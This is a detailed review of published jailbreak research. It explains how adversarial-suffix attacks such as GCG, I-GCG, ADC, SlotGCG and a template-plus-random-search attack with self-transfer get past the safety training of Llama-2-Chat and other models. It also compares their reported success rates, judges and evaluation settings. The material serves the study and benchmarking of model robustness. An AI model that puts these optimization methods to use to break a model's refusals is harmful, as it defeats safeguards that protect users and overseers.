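Random search finds working suffixes for the easier requests first. Self-transfer uses one of these suffixes as the starting point for harder requests to the same model. Andriushchenko and colleagues justify this with the general observation that the starting point matters a great deal in optimization.

A transferred suffix can help in two ways. It may already work on the new request, so no search is needed. Zou and colleagues had found that a single GCG suffix worked on 84% of new requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat. If the suffix fails, it may still bring the model close enough to compliance for small changes to succeed.

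The suffixes also transferred to some extent between model sizes, such as from the 7B to the 13B model, but the researchers repeated the whole procedure on each size to get the best results.

A toy example shows how the second effect could work. All the numbers in it are invented. Assume that the search on a hard request begins from an uninformative suffix (a cold start), where the log-probability of "Sure" is −16, or about 1 in 9 million. Another search begins from a transferred suffix (a warm start), where it is −5, or about 1 in 150. The model refuses in both cases. The first four random changes might go like this:

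| Change | Score from the cold start | Score from the warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Start | −16.00 | −5.0 |
| 1 | −16.02, rejected | −6.3, rejected |
| 2 | −16.01, rejected | −5.1, rejected |
| 3 | −15.95, kept | −4.5, kept |
| 4 | −15.97, rejected | −5.8, rejected |

Both searches accepted one change, but the cold search gained 0.05 and the warm search gained 0.5. The cold search is in a flat region, where almost no change makes a difference.

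Suppose that in both searches one change in 100 is an improvement and that these gains stay the same size. In 10,000 iterations, the cold search makes 100 gains of 0.05 and reaches −11. "Sure" now has a probability of about 1 in 60,000, so the model still refuses, and the search has used all its iterations. The warm search needs only nine gains of 0.5, or around 900 iterations, to reach −0.5, where the probability of "Sure" is about 61%. Both searches follow the same rules and differ only in their starting point.

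Flat regions are plausible here because some tokens may have an effect only in combination. If three particular tokens must appear together, adding just one may leave the score unchanged, and a search that keeps only improvements would then discard it. There are about 33 trillion ways to choose three tokens from Llama 2's vocabulary, so the search will almost never find the right three in a single change. A suffix that worked on another request already contains such combinations.

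### Results

Andriushchenko and colleagues reported these success rates as they added the components:

| Model | Template only | Template and random search | All three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat 7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama-2-Chat 13B | 0% | not reported | 100% |
| Llama-2-Chat 70B | 0% | not reported | 100% |
| Gemma-7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |

The paper gives the middle result for the 7B model as 50% in its results table but 48% in its text. With 50 requests, this is the difference between 25 successes and 24, so it doesn't affect the conclusion.

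With only 50 requests, the success rates are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is about 37% to 63% for 25 successes and about 93% to 100% for 50. These intervals don't overlap, so chance cannot explain the improvement from self-transfer. But succeeding on all 50 requests does not mean that the attack works on every possible request.

Self-transfer solved all 25 requests that the cold search had failed on, so it did more than give each request a second try. If every request had an even chance of success in a cold search, repeating the search on those 25 would solve about half of them, for a total of about 75%. The real figure would probably be lower, because the requests that failed are likely to be the harder ones.

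Template and random search together did no better on the 7B model than GCG. The PAIR paper had reported 54% for GCG, or 27 of 50 requests. On this evidence, the adaptive attack's whole lead over GCG came from self-transfer. The best earlier result was 92%, for PAP, an attack in which a language model rewrites requests to be more persuasive. PAP needed ten restarts to reach 92% and got 46% with one restart, the number that Andriushchenko and colleagues used.

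The evidence for the 13B and 70B models is more limited. The template alone failed and the full attack succeeded, but there is no result for the template with random search, so the experiment doesn't show how much self-transfer added. The paper's baselines are also less suitable for these models, because the GCG figures of 30% for the 13B and 38% for the 70B come from HarmBench, which used a different judge and included copyright requests on which almost every attack failed. The improvement from 38% to 100% on the 70B model therefore reflects both a stronger attack and an easier test.

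### How quickly the search succeeds

The ICLR 2025 version of Andriushchenko and colleagues' paper adds convergence curves, which plot the average log-probability of the target token and the success rate against the number of search iterations, with and without self-transfer. With self-transfer, the search makes progress in far fewer iterations.

These curves show that the warm search is ahead of the cold search after the same number of iterations on the same request. This helps to answer the objection that the 100% result in effect relies on extra computation for hard requests, because self-transfer builds on an earlier search, and that a longer cold search might have done just as well. However, the curves exclude the iterations used to find the starting suffix, so they show a benefit per request but not necessarily a saving overall.

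With self-transfer, the attack needed an average of 25 queries against Llama-2-7B-Chat on JailbreakBench, whereas a search from scratch may use thousands. With so few queries, the search can hardly have changed the starting suffix on many requests. In those cases, self-transfer probably helped less by giving the optimization a better starting point than by supplying a nearly universal suffix that sometimes needed small changes.

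### Llama-3 did not need self-transfer

The ICLR version also covers Llama-3-Instruct-8B, a newer model from Meta. Template and random search reached a 100% success rate on this model without self-transfer, so self-transfer could only make the attack faster.

Self-transfer added 50 percentage points on Llama-2-7B-Chat, 16 on Gemma-7B and none on Llama-3-Instruct-8B, so its importance depends on the model. On HarmBench's R2D2, self-transfer barely helped, but a different template worked.

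The Llama-3 results also make it harder to attribute the need for self-transfer to the general strength of a model's defenses. Boreiko and colleagues found that GCG succeeded on 9% of requests to Llama-3-8B and 36% of requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat. By that measure Llama-3 was more robust, yet random search with the template but without self-transfer succeeded on every request to Llama-3 and only half of those to Llama-2. Llama-3 may have followed the template's instructions more closely, which would have given the search a better start, but the success rates alone cannot confirm this.

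### What the experiment leaves open

In the experiment on the 7B model, adding self-transfer to the template and random search closed the remaining half of the gap. The gains of 0 points for the template, 50 for random search and 50 for self-transfer should not be read as each component's share of the credit, because they depend on the order in which the researchers added the components.

Other studies fill in some of the missing combinations on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Sitawarin and colleagues ran a random search with no template and no self-transfer on 50 AdvBench requests, with the model's default system prompt. It obtained harmful answers to 26% of them. Liu and colleagues tested a warm start with GCG and no template, on HarmBench's standard requests. The closest results for each combination are:

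| Template | Search | Start | Success on 7B | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | None | None | 0% | Andriushchenko and colleagues |
| No | Random search | Cold | 26% | Sitawarin and colleagues |
| Yes | Random search | Cold | 50% | Andriushchenko and colleagues |
| Yes | Random search | Warm | 100% | Andriushchenko and colleagues |
| No | GCG, shared suffix | Cold | 19.5% | Liu and colleagues |
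| No | GCG, shared suffix | Warm | 39.0% | Liu and colleagues |

If we add the template first, it is credited with no improvement and random search with 50 points. If we add random search first, it is credited with 26 points and the template with the other 24, even though the final attack is the same. A component that achieves nothing alone may be essential in combination.

Even this calculation is rough, because the two random searches differed. Sitawarin and colleagues simulated a commercial API that reveals only the five most likely tokens. Scoring one candidate could take several queries, so their limit of 25,000 queries allowed far fewer candidates. They also had people read the answers, and counted a request as broken if any answer during the search was clearly harmful. Their gradient-free version of GCG, which had full access to the log-probabilities and tested up to 512,000 candidates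 per request, reached 78% with no template. Template and random search together reached only 50%, in at most 10,000 iterations per attempt. How much the template adds must therefore depend on how long the search runs.

Liu and colleagues' warm start doubled GCG's success rate within the same total of 500 steps, which suggests that a good starting point helps even without a template or random search. Their method differs slightly from self-transfer as used here, because the starting suffix came from an easier goal rather than an easier request. They first searched for a suffix that made the model begin with an affirmative token on any request, then optimized it further for the full target sentence.

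Andriushchenko and colleagues did not run random search with self-transfer but without the template, which would show whether the template still matters once the search has a good start. They also did not run GCG with their template and starting suffix. If GCG also reached 100% under those conditions, the reversal could not be credited to random search, whose only advantages would be that it is simpler and takes less compute. GCG probably would reach 100%, since it and gradient-free search had equal results in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, though that comparison used neither the template nor the starting suffix.

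### A different template and a different judge

In another test, reported in the paper's appendix, Andriushchenko and colleagues replaced their main template with one that contains an example of unsafe behaviour for the model to imitate, but kept random search and self-transfer. With GPT-4 as the judge, the attack succeeded on 76% of requests to the 7B model and 88% of requests to the 13B model.

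These rates are high, so the attack does not depend on the exact wording of the main template. But they are 24 and 12 points below 100%, so the choice of template did matter. This is better evidence for the template's contribution than the 0% that the main template scored alone on this model in the main experiment, because here the other two components were present.

The same appendix shows how much the measured success rate depends on the judge. The researchers also applied the older rule from Zou and colleagues, which looks for phrases typical of a refusal, to the same answers that GPT-4 had judged. Under this rule, the attack with the second template succeeded on only 16% of requests to the 7B model and 54% of requests to the 13B model.

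Either judge could be wrong. The string-matching rule rejects any answer that contains a listed phrase, even if the model complies and only adds a warning. GPT-4 may have given 10 out of 10 to some answers that were not harmful. JailbreakBench found that GPT-4 agreed with experts far more often than string matching did, which favours the higher figures. But the two judges differ by 60 points on the 7B model, so the 76% is only a rough figure.

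The main result does not rest on GPT-4 alone, since JailbreakBench's 90% came from a different judge.

### An independent repetition

Boreiko and colleagues wrote their own version of the attack and compared it with GCG on 300 HarmBench requests, leaving out the copyright ones. They ran both attacks with Llama 2's safety system prompt in place and used HarmBench's judge to score the answers. The judge's verdicts matched the researchers' hand labels on 92% of 2,000 answers.

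| Model | GCG | Template and random search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat 7B | 36% | 82% |
| Llama-2-Chat 13B | 28% | 96% |
| Llama-3 8B | 9% | 95% |
| Vicuna 13B | 70% | 98% |

Their version also began from a ready-made template and suffix, so it repeats the whole attack without separating its components. For the 13B model, it provides the fair comparison missing from the original paper. With the same requests and judge, the gap was 68 percentage points, about as large as the 70 points between the original paper's 100% and HarmBench's 30%.

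Several differences could explain why the attack reached 82% on the 7B model rather than the original 100%. The requests were different, and on the first 50 of them the attack reached 90%. Boreiko and colleagues also made the model always choose its most probable token. They point out that the original attack allowed some randomness in the answers, so it could succeed by drawing a harmful one by luck. To save computation, they generated and judged full answers at no more than ten points in each search, which gave the attack fewer chances to succeed and the judge fewer chances to make a mistake. But they allowed the search up to 100,000 steps, ten times the original limit.

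The repetition also reverses the robustness ranking of the two Llama-2-Chat models. The 13B model looks slightly more robust than the 7B under GCG, but the 7B is clearly harder to jailbreak under the adaptive attack. Among the six Llama models tested, from Llama 2 to Llama 3.2, Llama-2-7B-Chat was the most robust to template and random search, which still jailbroke it on more than four requests in five.

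## Experiments that improved gradient-based attacks

Several research groups raised GCG's success rate on Llama-2-Chat 7B from about 50% to between 80% and 100% while still using gradients, so its reliance on gradients was not what had limited it. They mostly changed default settings, such as the target string, the starting suffix and the position of the optimized tokens in the prompt.

Three papers from 2024 compared GCG with a modified version, using a separate search for each request. Jia, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, changed the target, the update rule and the starting point, and called the result I-GCG. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *AttnGCG*, added a term to the loss. Hu, Yu and colleagues, in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization* (2024), kept the loss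 but replaced the optimizer with one they call ADC. On Llama-2-7B-Chat and AdvBench requests, they reported:

| Modified attack | Requests | Step limit | System prompt | GCG | Modified attack's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-GCG | 50 | not stated | not stated | 54% | 100% |
| AttnGCG | 100 | 500 | none | 48% | 58% |
| AttnGCG | 100 | 1,000 | Meta's | 46% | 57% |
| ADC | 520 | 5,000 | default | 53.8% | 96.2% |

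The GCG baselines are all fairly close to the 56% that Zou and colleagues first reported, so the improvements do not come from unusually weak baselines.

### I-GCG

Jia and colleagues discarded answers that contained typical refusal phrases, had GPT-3.5 judge the rest, and checked by hand the ones that passed.

Jia and colleagues noticed that a model can begin with GCG's usual target, "Sure, here is", and then refuse. They therefore extended the target with a phrase in which the model describes its own output as harmful. They think a suffix optimized for the plain target carries too little information to keep the model answering. The phrase may also help because a refusal fits poorly after it. Five other wordings of the phrase also gave a 100% attack success rate, so the exact wording hardly matters.

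The new update rule lets the search replace several tokens in one step. GCG keeps only the best single-token change, while I-GCG takes the seven best and builds seven suffixes from them. The first suffix contains only the best change, the second adds the next best, and so on. If two changes affect the same position, the later one replaces the earlier one. Changes that help separately may interfere with each other, so the algorithm computes the loss for all seven suffixes and keeps the one with the lowest loss. The first suffix is the one GCG would have chosen, so a step never ends with a higher loss than GCG would have reached from the same candidates. On the single request that Jia and colleagues used to choose the number seven, the search converged in about 400 steps, compared with about 2,000 for GCG.

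To choose a starting point for the suffix search, the researchers first tracked GCG's loss on different kinds of request. It fell quickly on requests about fraud and slowly on requests for pornography. They then picked a fraud request at random, found a suffix for it, and started the search on every other request from that suffix.

They tested each change separately and then all three together on Llama-2-7B-Chat:

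| Change to GCG | Success rate | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 510 |
| Richer target string | 82% | 955 |
| Several tokens per step | 72% | 418 |
| Start from another request's suffix | 68% | 64 |
| All three | 100% | 55 |

The richer target helped most, with a gain of 14 requests out of 50, too many to be due to chance. But it nearly doubled the number of steps because the model has to produce a longer and stranger text. The other two changes made the search faster, but their gains of nine and seven requests could be due to chance if we treat the runs as independent samples.

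The three separate gains add up to 60 percentage points, but GCG was only 46 points short of 100%, so some requests must have been vulnerable to more than one of the changes. Jia and colleagues did not test the changes in pairs, so the table doesn't show whether two of them would have been enough to reach 100%.

The row for the starting suffix may also include some of the effect of the other two changes, the richer target and the new update rule. Jia and colleagues write that they used I-GCG itself to find that suffix. If they did the same in this experiment, both changes had already helped to produce the suffix the search started from.

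The averages probably leave out failed searches. With the new starting point alone, 16 of the 50 requests failed. If those searches had each run for 955 steps, they would have raised the average above 300 on their own. The average of 64 steps therefore reflects the requests that became easy rather than the typical length of an attempt.

Two other attacks in the same paper made smaller changes to GCG. MAC adds momentum to GCG's gradients, and Probe Sampling uses a small model to filter candidates. Both reached 56% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, only two points above GCG, so a better search procedure does not always help much if the target and starting point stay the same.

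Other researchers have not reproduced I-GCG's 100% success rate. Liu, Zhou and Yan (2024), in *Boosting Jailbreak Transferability for Large Language Models*, entered an AI Singapore competition whose website scored attacks on 50 requests. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG scored 46% and I-GCG 54%. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, used I-GCG to search for one suffix that would work on many requests, and it scored 29.8%, compared with 43.7% for GCG. Jia and colleagues had not tested I-GCG for that purpose on this model, and Liu, Zhou and Yan do not say whether they used the special starting suffix. Even so, these results are a reason to treat the 100% as I-GCG's best case rather than its usual performance.

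### An attention term in the loss

A language model's attention weights determine how much it draws on each earlier token when it produces a new one. Wang and colleagues measured the average last-layer attention from the reply's tokens to the suffix's tokens. During GCG runs on Llama-2-7B-Chat, this average rose along with the success rate, while attention to the request and the system prompt generally fell.

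To find out whether higher attention to the suffix makes an attack more successful, they added it to the loss:

L = L_target − w × A_suffix,

where L_target is GCG's usual loss, A_suffix is the attention to the suffix, and w is a weight, set to 100 for the 7B model. They kept L_target because a model that largely ignores the request may write about something else.

With GPT-4 as the judge, the attention term raised the success rate on the 7B model by 10 percentage points without the safety system prompt and by 11 points with it. On the 13B model, the gains were 4 and 2 points. With 100 requests, any of these differences could be due to chance. But the success rate rose on all seven models in the main comparison, which suggests a small real effect.

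A later comparison contradicts this for Llama-2-Chat. In *SlotGCG*, Jeong, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran both attacks on 50 AdvBench requests. AttnGCG succeeded on 42% of them against the 7B model and 20% against the 13B, while plain GCG succeeded on 52% and 58%. The attention term is therefore the least convincing of the improvements.

### Replacing the optimizer

ADC uses GCG's loss and a 20-token suffix, but it follows the gradients directly, whereas GCG uses them only to choose which token swaps to test. Following them directly requires a continuous search space, so ADC represents each position in the suffix as a weighted blend of all the tokens in the vocabulary and adjusts the weights a little at a time.

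A model's user can only enter real tokens, so each blend has to become a single token by the end. Hu and colleagues argue that earlier continuous methods, such as PEZ and GBDA, fail at this step because rounding a broad blend to its largest component changes it so much that the loss jumps back up.

ADC therefore narrows the blends gradually. At each step, it counts the target tokens that the model still predicts wrongly, m, and allows each position to mix about

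S = eᵐ

tokens. With eleven wrong predictions, S exceeds the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary and has no effect. With three, each position may mix about 20 tokens, and with one, two or three tokens. When every prediction is right, S is 1 and each position holds a real token.

On Llama-2-7B-Chat with the default system prompt, ADC succeeded on 96.2% of 520 AdvBench requests and GCG on 53.8%. The HarmBench classifier judged both attacks, which used about the same amount of computation. This result is the clearest evidence that gradient-based attacks can work well on this model. ADC started from 16 random points in parallel, which shows that such an attack doesn't need a template or suffix from an earlier success.

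Hu and colleagues then varied ADC's settings on the 7B model. When they fixed the number of tokens per blend instead of adapting it, the success rate was 29% with one token, 62.3% with two and 0% with three. The attack also depends on momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next. The success rate was 96.2% at the default momentum of 0.99, 27.7% at 0.5 and 4% without momentum. Testing ADC only without momentum could therefore have made Llama-2-7B-Chat look almost immune to it.

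ADC was less effective on the larger model. A variant called ADC+ finishes with up to 100 steps of GCG on the requests that remain unsolved. It succeeded on 92% of HarmBench's standard requests with the 7B model but 56.5% with the 13B. HarmBench reports GCG success rates of 34.5% and 28%, respectively, on the same requests. Measured by ADC+, the 13B model is much more robust than the 7B, whereas Boreiko and colleagues found the opposite using a template and random search.

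### Adding text to the prompt

Standard GCG requires the model to begin its answer with a particular sentence, but the user's message contains only the request and the suffix, so nothing in it asks for that sentence. In *Guiding not Forcing*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this an unnecessary constraint because a harmful answer can begin in many other ways. They also object to scoring every token of the target, since small differences in wording or formatting near its end do not matter.

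They made two changes. They wrote the target text into the prompt with an instruction to begin the reply with it, and they computed the loss only on the target's opening tokens. In each run, they optimized a single string of 100 tokens for 500 steps on 20 HarmBench requests and tested it on the 200 standard ones. The averages over three runs were:

| Target text in the prompt | Tokens in the loss | Llama-2-Chat 7B | Llama-3-Instruct 8B |
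|---|---|---|---|
| No | all | 50.8% | 31.5% |
| No | opening only | 20.7% | 25.8% |
| Yes | all | 81.7% | 51.0% |
| Yes | opening only | 77.8% | 85.2% |

This experiment is more informative than most because it tested all four combinations of the two changes, stating the target in the prompt and loosening the loss. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the whole improvement came from stating the target. The looser loss made no clear difference when the prompt included the target, and it appears to have weakened the attack when the prompt didn't. On Llama-3, the two changes worked best together. The full method also put the optimized tokens before the request rather than after it, which may have affected the results.

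The 20.7% figure is further evidence that the first-token objective of Andriushchenko and colleagues depends on their template to keep the model answering. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the instruction in the prompt served this purpose.

Other combinations of GCG with added text also did well. Wang and colleagues ran AutoDAN and then used GCG to optimize the result further. Without the safety system prompt, AutoDAN alone succeeded on 35% of requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG alone on 48%, and the combination on 86%. Putting an example of a harmful question and answer in the prompt instead helped less. The example alone never worked, and with GCG it succeeded on 56% of requests.

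Liu, Zhou and Yan wrote a fixed template for the request and a target string to match it. This raised GCG's competition score on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 46% to 80% and cut the average number of steps from 540 to 280.

Three of these four combinations of added text and gradient search reached 80% or more without starting from another request's suffix. Andriushchenko and colleagues had reached 50% on the same model with a template and random search before adding self-transfer. The templates, requests and judges differ, so these results do not prove that gradient search is better than random search, but they leave little reason to think it is worse.

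### Warm starts with and without gradients

I-GCG's starting suffix and self-transfer are essentially the same idea. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, describing self-transfer as concurrent work that uses random search, while they use GCG.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tried self-transfer because starting points matter in optimization generally. Jia and colleagues had seen that some requests were easier than others and expected the suffixes for different requests to have parts in common. Both groups found a benefit, which is better evidence than either result alone because the effect cannot be specific to one algorithm. The evidence is still narrow, since both groups used Llama-2-7B-Chat and 50 requests from AdvBench, and random search did not need self-transfer on Llama-3.

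The warm start raised the success rate of random search with a template from 50% to 100%. For GCG without a template, it raised the success rate less, from 54% to 68%, but cut the average number of steps from 510 to 64. This difference may come from the number of candidates each search can test. GCG usually tests hundreds at every step, so it can often make progress from a bad starting point if it runs long enough. Random search tests one at a time and is more likely to run out of steps before it makes progress. If so, a warm start would mostly save time for GCG and prevent failures for random search.

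Results from a second track of the competition, where the attack had a much smaller budget, fit this explanation. The organizers limited computing resources, so Liu, Zhou and Yan ran at most 100 steps with 32 candidates each, or 3,200 candidates per request. Their attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat succeeded 65.7% of the time without a warm start and 91.4% of the time when they started from suffixes they had found in the first track.

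This attack combined a template, gradients and a warm start, which is close to the experiment that Andriushchenko and colleagues did not run. It reached a success rate of more than 90% while testing less than a third of the 10,000 candidates that their random search could test. This supports the view that random search was not the reason the adaptive attack succeeded where GCG had failed.

### One shared suffix or many separate ones

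Results conflict on whether GCG works better on Llama-2-7B-Chat with one suffix for many requests or a new suffix for each. In the original GCG paper, the shared suffix had a success rate of 84% to 88%, compared with 56% for individual suffixes. HarmBench found the reverse, with 21.2% for the shared suffix and 32.5% for individual suffixes.

Wang and colleagues got a result similar to the original. Their shared GCG suffix worked on 87% of new AdvBench requests, while separate suffixes worked on 48%. However, they ran each separate search once, but ran the shared search ten times and kept the suffix that did best on the training requests.

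They chose from ten runs because the shared search adds requests one at a time and can get stuck. If it never succeeds on the first request, it uses all its steps there and produces a suffix that has failed even on that request, so a single unlucky run can score very low. The three baseline runs by Yang and colleagues also varied widely, averaging 50.8% with a standard deviation of 14.7 points.

When the shared search does not get stuck, it has an advantage over a separate search from scratch because each time it adds a request, it continues from a suffix that already works on the earlier ones. This warm start could explain why the shared suffix did better in the original paper, months before anyone tested warm starts on their own. The shared search also does more computation per step.

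HarmBench's requests are more varied than AdvBench's, so a single suffix may cover them less well, but this cannot be the whole explanation. The shared-suffix GCG baselines of Yang and colleagues and of Xiao and colleagues reached success rates of 50.8% and 43.7% on HarmBench's standard requests, both higher than the 34.5% HarmBench reported for separate suffixes on the same requests.

When a shared suffix works better than suffixes searched for separately, the separate searches have probably missed suffixes that work. HarmBench's opposite result could come from a run that got stuck, poor coverage of varied requests, or other differences in setup. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to run both versions several times on the same requests with the same total computation.

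### Results from 2026

In 2026, Jeong and colleagues questioned another of GCG's defaults, placing the optimized tokens at the end of the prompt. In a pilot experiment on Llama-2-7B-Chat, they inserted five tokens at every possible position in each of 50 requests and ran GCG for 100 steps each time. The end of the prompt was not the best position for any of the 50 requests.

Trying every position takes a lot of compute, so the SlotGCG method estimates which ones are promising. It puts a test token in every gap between the tokens of the request, runs the model once, and measures how much attention each test token receives from the formatting tokens that follow the user's message. It then places more of the tokens to be optimized in the gaps whose test tokens received the most attention, and runs GCG or one of its variants as usual.

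On 50 AdvBench requests, the method raised plain GCG's success rate from 52% to 80% on the 7B model and from 58% to 78% on the 13B. The average number of steps to a success on the 7B model fell from 138 to about 41. The highest rates came from applying the method to GCG variants, three of which reached 90% on the 7B model and one of which reached 94% on the 13B. The paper calls the variant that reached 94% "I-GCG" but attributes it to different researchers from Jia and colleagues, so it is probably a different attack from theirs.

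Jeong and colleagues filtered out refusals, used GPT-4 as a judge and then checked the answers by hand. Their search stopped as soon as GPT-4 accepted an answer. If GPT-4 accepted one wrongly, the researchers counted the attack as a failure after the hand check, even though more search steps might have succeeded. They noticed this because some attacks scored higher against a defended model than against an undefended one. They explain that the defense blocked weak answers that would have ended the search too early. The 90% and 94% figures may therefore be slightly too low.

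Xiao and colleagues obtained their highest rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat, 82.7%, with a single string used for all 200 of HarmBench's standard requests. They found it by combining the guiding loss of Yang and colleagues with many short searches instead of one long one. Finding a shared string is harder than finding a new suffix for each request, so the result is not necessarily weaker than the 90% of Jeong and colleagues. The paper by Xiao and colleagues warrants some caution because the standard deviations in an appendix table on another model are placeholders, according to its caption.

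## Why papers report 3% to 88% for the same attack

In many of the experiments that tried to improve GCG, the plain version succeeded on about half the requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, but other papers report much higher or lower rates. *Sockpuppetting* (Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, 2026) lists five published figures for this model on AdvBench: 88%, 68%, 43%, 33% and 23.7%. It attributes the spread to GCG's randomness. JailbreakBench reports 3% on a different set of requests.

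The 88% is the success rate of Zou and colleagues' shared suffix on the same 25 requests they had optimized it for, so it is not a typical result. The other four figures come from papers that introduced competing attacks: COLD-Attack, AdvPrompter and two unrelated methods both called AutoDAN. These papers may not have run the same test either. *Bag of Tricks* (Xu, Liu and Liu, 2024) reports that the paper on the genetic-algorithm version of AutoDAN left out the safety system prompt, while the AdvPrompter paper used it for only some models.

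Xu and colleagues also built a benchmark, JailTrickBench, to measure how such settings affect attacks. Later, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) changed small details of GCG's implementation in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, and Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) had eight different judges evaluate the same answers in *What Counts as Attack Success?*. When these two studies are included, the main results for GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat range from 2% to 91%.

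### The figures and their settings

The table gives the main results for unmodified GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Dashes mark settings that remain unclear.

| Success rate | Source | Requests | Suffix | Safety system prompt | Steps | Judge | Answer length and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | Beyer and colleagues, whitespace corrected | 100 HarmBench | Separate | No | 250 | Success at any step counts | Own code |
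| 88% | Zou and colleagues, training requests | 25 AdvBench | Shared | Yes | 500 | Reasonable attempt to comply | Original code |
| 84% | Zou and colleagues, new requests | 100 AdvBench | Shared | Yes | 500 | Reasonable attempt to comply | Original code |
| 63% | Beyer and colleagues, whitespace not corrected | 100 HarmBench | Separate | No | 250 | Success at any step counts | Own code |
| 56% | Zou and colleagues | 100 AdvBench | Separate | Yes | 500 | Reasonable attempt to comply | Original code |
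| 54% | Jia and colleagues | 50 AdvBench | Separate | – | – | Refusal phrases, GPT-3.5, then by hand | – |
| 53.8% | Hu and colleagues | 520 AdvBench | Separate | Yes | – | HarmBench classifier | – |
| 52% | Jeong and colleagues | 50 AdvBench | Separate | – | – | Refusal phrases, GPT-4, then by hand | – |
| 48% | Wang and colleagues | 100 AdvBench | Separate | No | 500 | GPT-4 | – |
| 46% | Wang and colleagues | 100 AdvBench | Separate | Yes | 1,000 | GPT-4 | – |
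| 36% | Boreiko and colleagues | 300 HarmBench | Separate | Yes | – | HarmBench classifier | – |
| 34.5% | Mazeika and colleagues | 200 HarmBench | Separate | – | – | HarmBench classifier | 512 tokens, own code |
| 21.2% | Mazeika and colleagues | 400 HarmBench | Shared | – | – | HarmBench classifier, copyright check | 512 tokens, own code |
| 18% | Nguyen and colleagues | 50 AdvBench | – | – | 250 | Language model | – |
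| 4.2% | Wan and colleagues | 520 AdvBench | – | – | 100 | One researcher | – |
| 3% | Chao and colleagues | 100 JailbreakBench | Separate | Yes | 500 | Llama-3-70B | 150 tokens, default code |
| 2% | Xu and colleagues | 50 AdvBench | – | – | 500 | GPT-4 | 150 tokens, modified stopping rule |

The "yes" for Zou and colleagues relies on Xu and colleagues' description of the settings Zou's team used. It is also unclear how Zou's team judged the answers. Chao and colleagues say it used the string-matching rule, while Beyer and colleagues list its paper among those that had people check the answers.

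Despite the wide range, six of the AdvBench results lie between 46% and 56%. They come from five research groups that used different judges, and some of the results were obtained with the safety system prompt and some without it. The three lowest AdvBench results, 18%, 4.2% and 2%, all come from smaller searches. Nguyen and colleagues ran half the default number of steps, Xu and colleagues tested 64 candidates per step instead of 512, and Wan and colleagues cut both numbers. JailbreakBench's 3% is harder to explain because Chao and colleagues ran GCG with its full default budget.

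### Sampling error

Even with identical methods, two papers that test different requests will get somewhat different rates. If an attack succeeds on a share p of n requests, an approximate 95% confidence interval for its rate on similar requests is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With 50 requests and p = 0.5, this gives 0.5 ± 0.139, or about 36% to 64%. Other formulas move the ends by a point or less. The difference between two independent tests is uncertain by a factor of √2 more:

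| Requests per test | 95% interval around an observed 50% | Difference that chance could produce between two tests |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 30% to 70% | 28 points |
| 50 | 36% to 64% | 20 points |
| 100 | 40% to 60% | 14 points |
| 200 | 43% to 57% | 10 points |
| 520 | 46% to 54% | 6 points |

Sampling error can therefore explain all the differences among the six results between 46% and 56%, but not the difference between 56% and 3% with 100 requests each. These calculations treat the requests as a random sample of those an attacker might make. Beyer and colleagues point out that real requests won't come from the same simple distribution as a benchmark, so the uncertainty about a model's robustness in practice is larger. Comparing two attacks on the same requests is usually more precise, because both are then tested on the same easy and hard cases.

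GCG's own randomness is a separate matter, and its effect depends on how many searches a result combines. With separate suffixes, each request has its own search. If the search for request i succeeds with probability pᵢ, and the searches are independent, the variance of the overall rate between reruns is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / n²,

which is never more than p(1 − p)/n, where p is now the average of the pᵢ. For 100 requests with an average rate of 50%, the standard deviation between reruns is thus at most 5 points. Lucky and unlucky searches mostly cancel out, so randomness is a poor explanation for large differences between separate-suffix results.

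Randomness matters more with a shared suffix because every request depends on one search. The standard deviation across Yang and colleagues' three baseline runs was 14.7 points. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis found a more extreme case on another model, Qwen3-8B. A shared suffix that they lengthened one token at a time worked on only one of 100 new requests. They suspect that the optimization failed, because the suffix's loss was unusually high. A second run with a slightly different target string reached 57%.

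### Answer length

In HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues found that changing only the length of the model's answers shifted success rates measured by string matching by up to 30 percentage points. They called comparisons between papers that had not standardized answer length "effectively meaningless".

String matching counts an attack as successful if the answer contains no refusal phrase, and a longer answer is more likely to contain one. The model may begin by agreeing and refuse 60 tokens later, or comply and add a warning at the end. If the evaluation stops at 50 tokens, both count as successes. The same model can therefore look more vulnerable to the same suffix only because the researchers cut its answers short.

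Short answers can have the opposite effect under a judge that assesses content. JailbreakBench's judge requires specific details, and an answer cut off at 150 tokens may not have reached them. Beyer and colleagues recommend letting the model finish its answer, as it would for a real user. Mazeika and colleagues designed HarmBench's classifier to be less sensitive to length. They also found that many older judges failed on unusual cases, such as answers that refuse first and then comply, random harmless paragraphs, and answers to a different harmful request.

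### The judge

Chao and colleagues compared six judges with expert labels on 300 answers. Their reported error rates imply that the experts labeled 110 answers harmful and 190 harmless.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Harmless answers counted as jailbreaks | Harmful answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
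| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

String matching wrongly counted about 122 of the 190 harmless answers (64%) as jailbreaks, but this rate may not apply to Llama-2-Chat's refusals. A third of the 300 examples are harmless questions from XSTest, and a normal, helpful answer to one of these contains no refusal phrase, so string matching counts it as a jailbreak. Llama-2-Chat usually refuses in standard wording that the list of refusal phrases covers.

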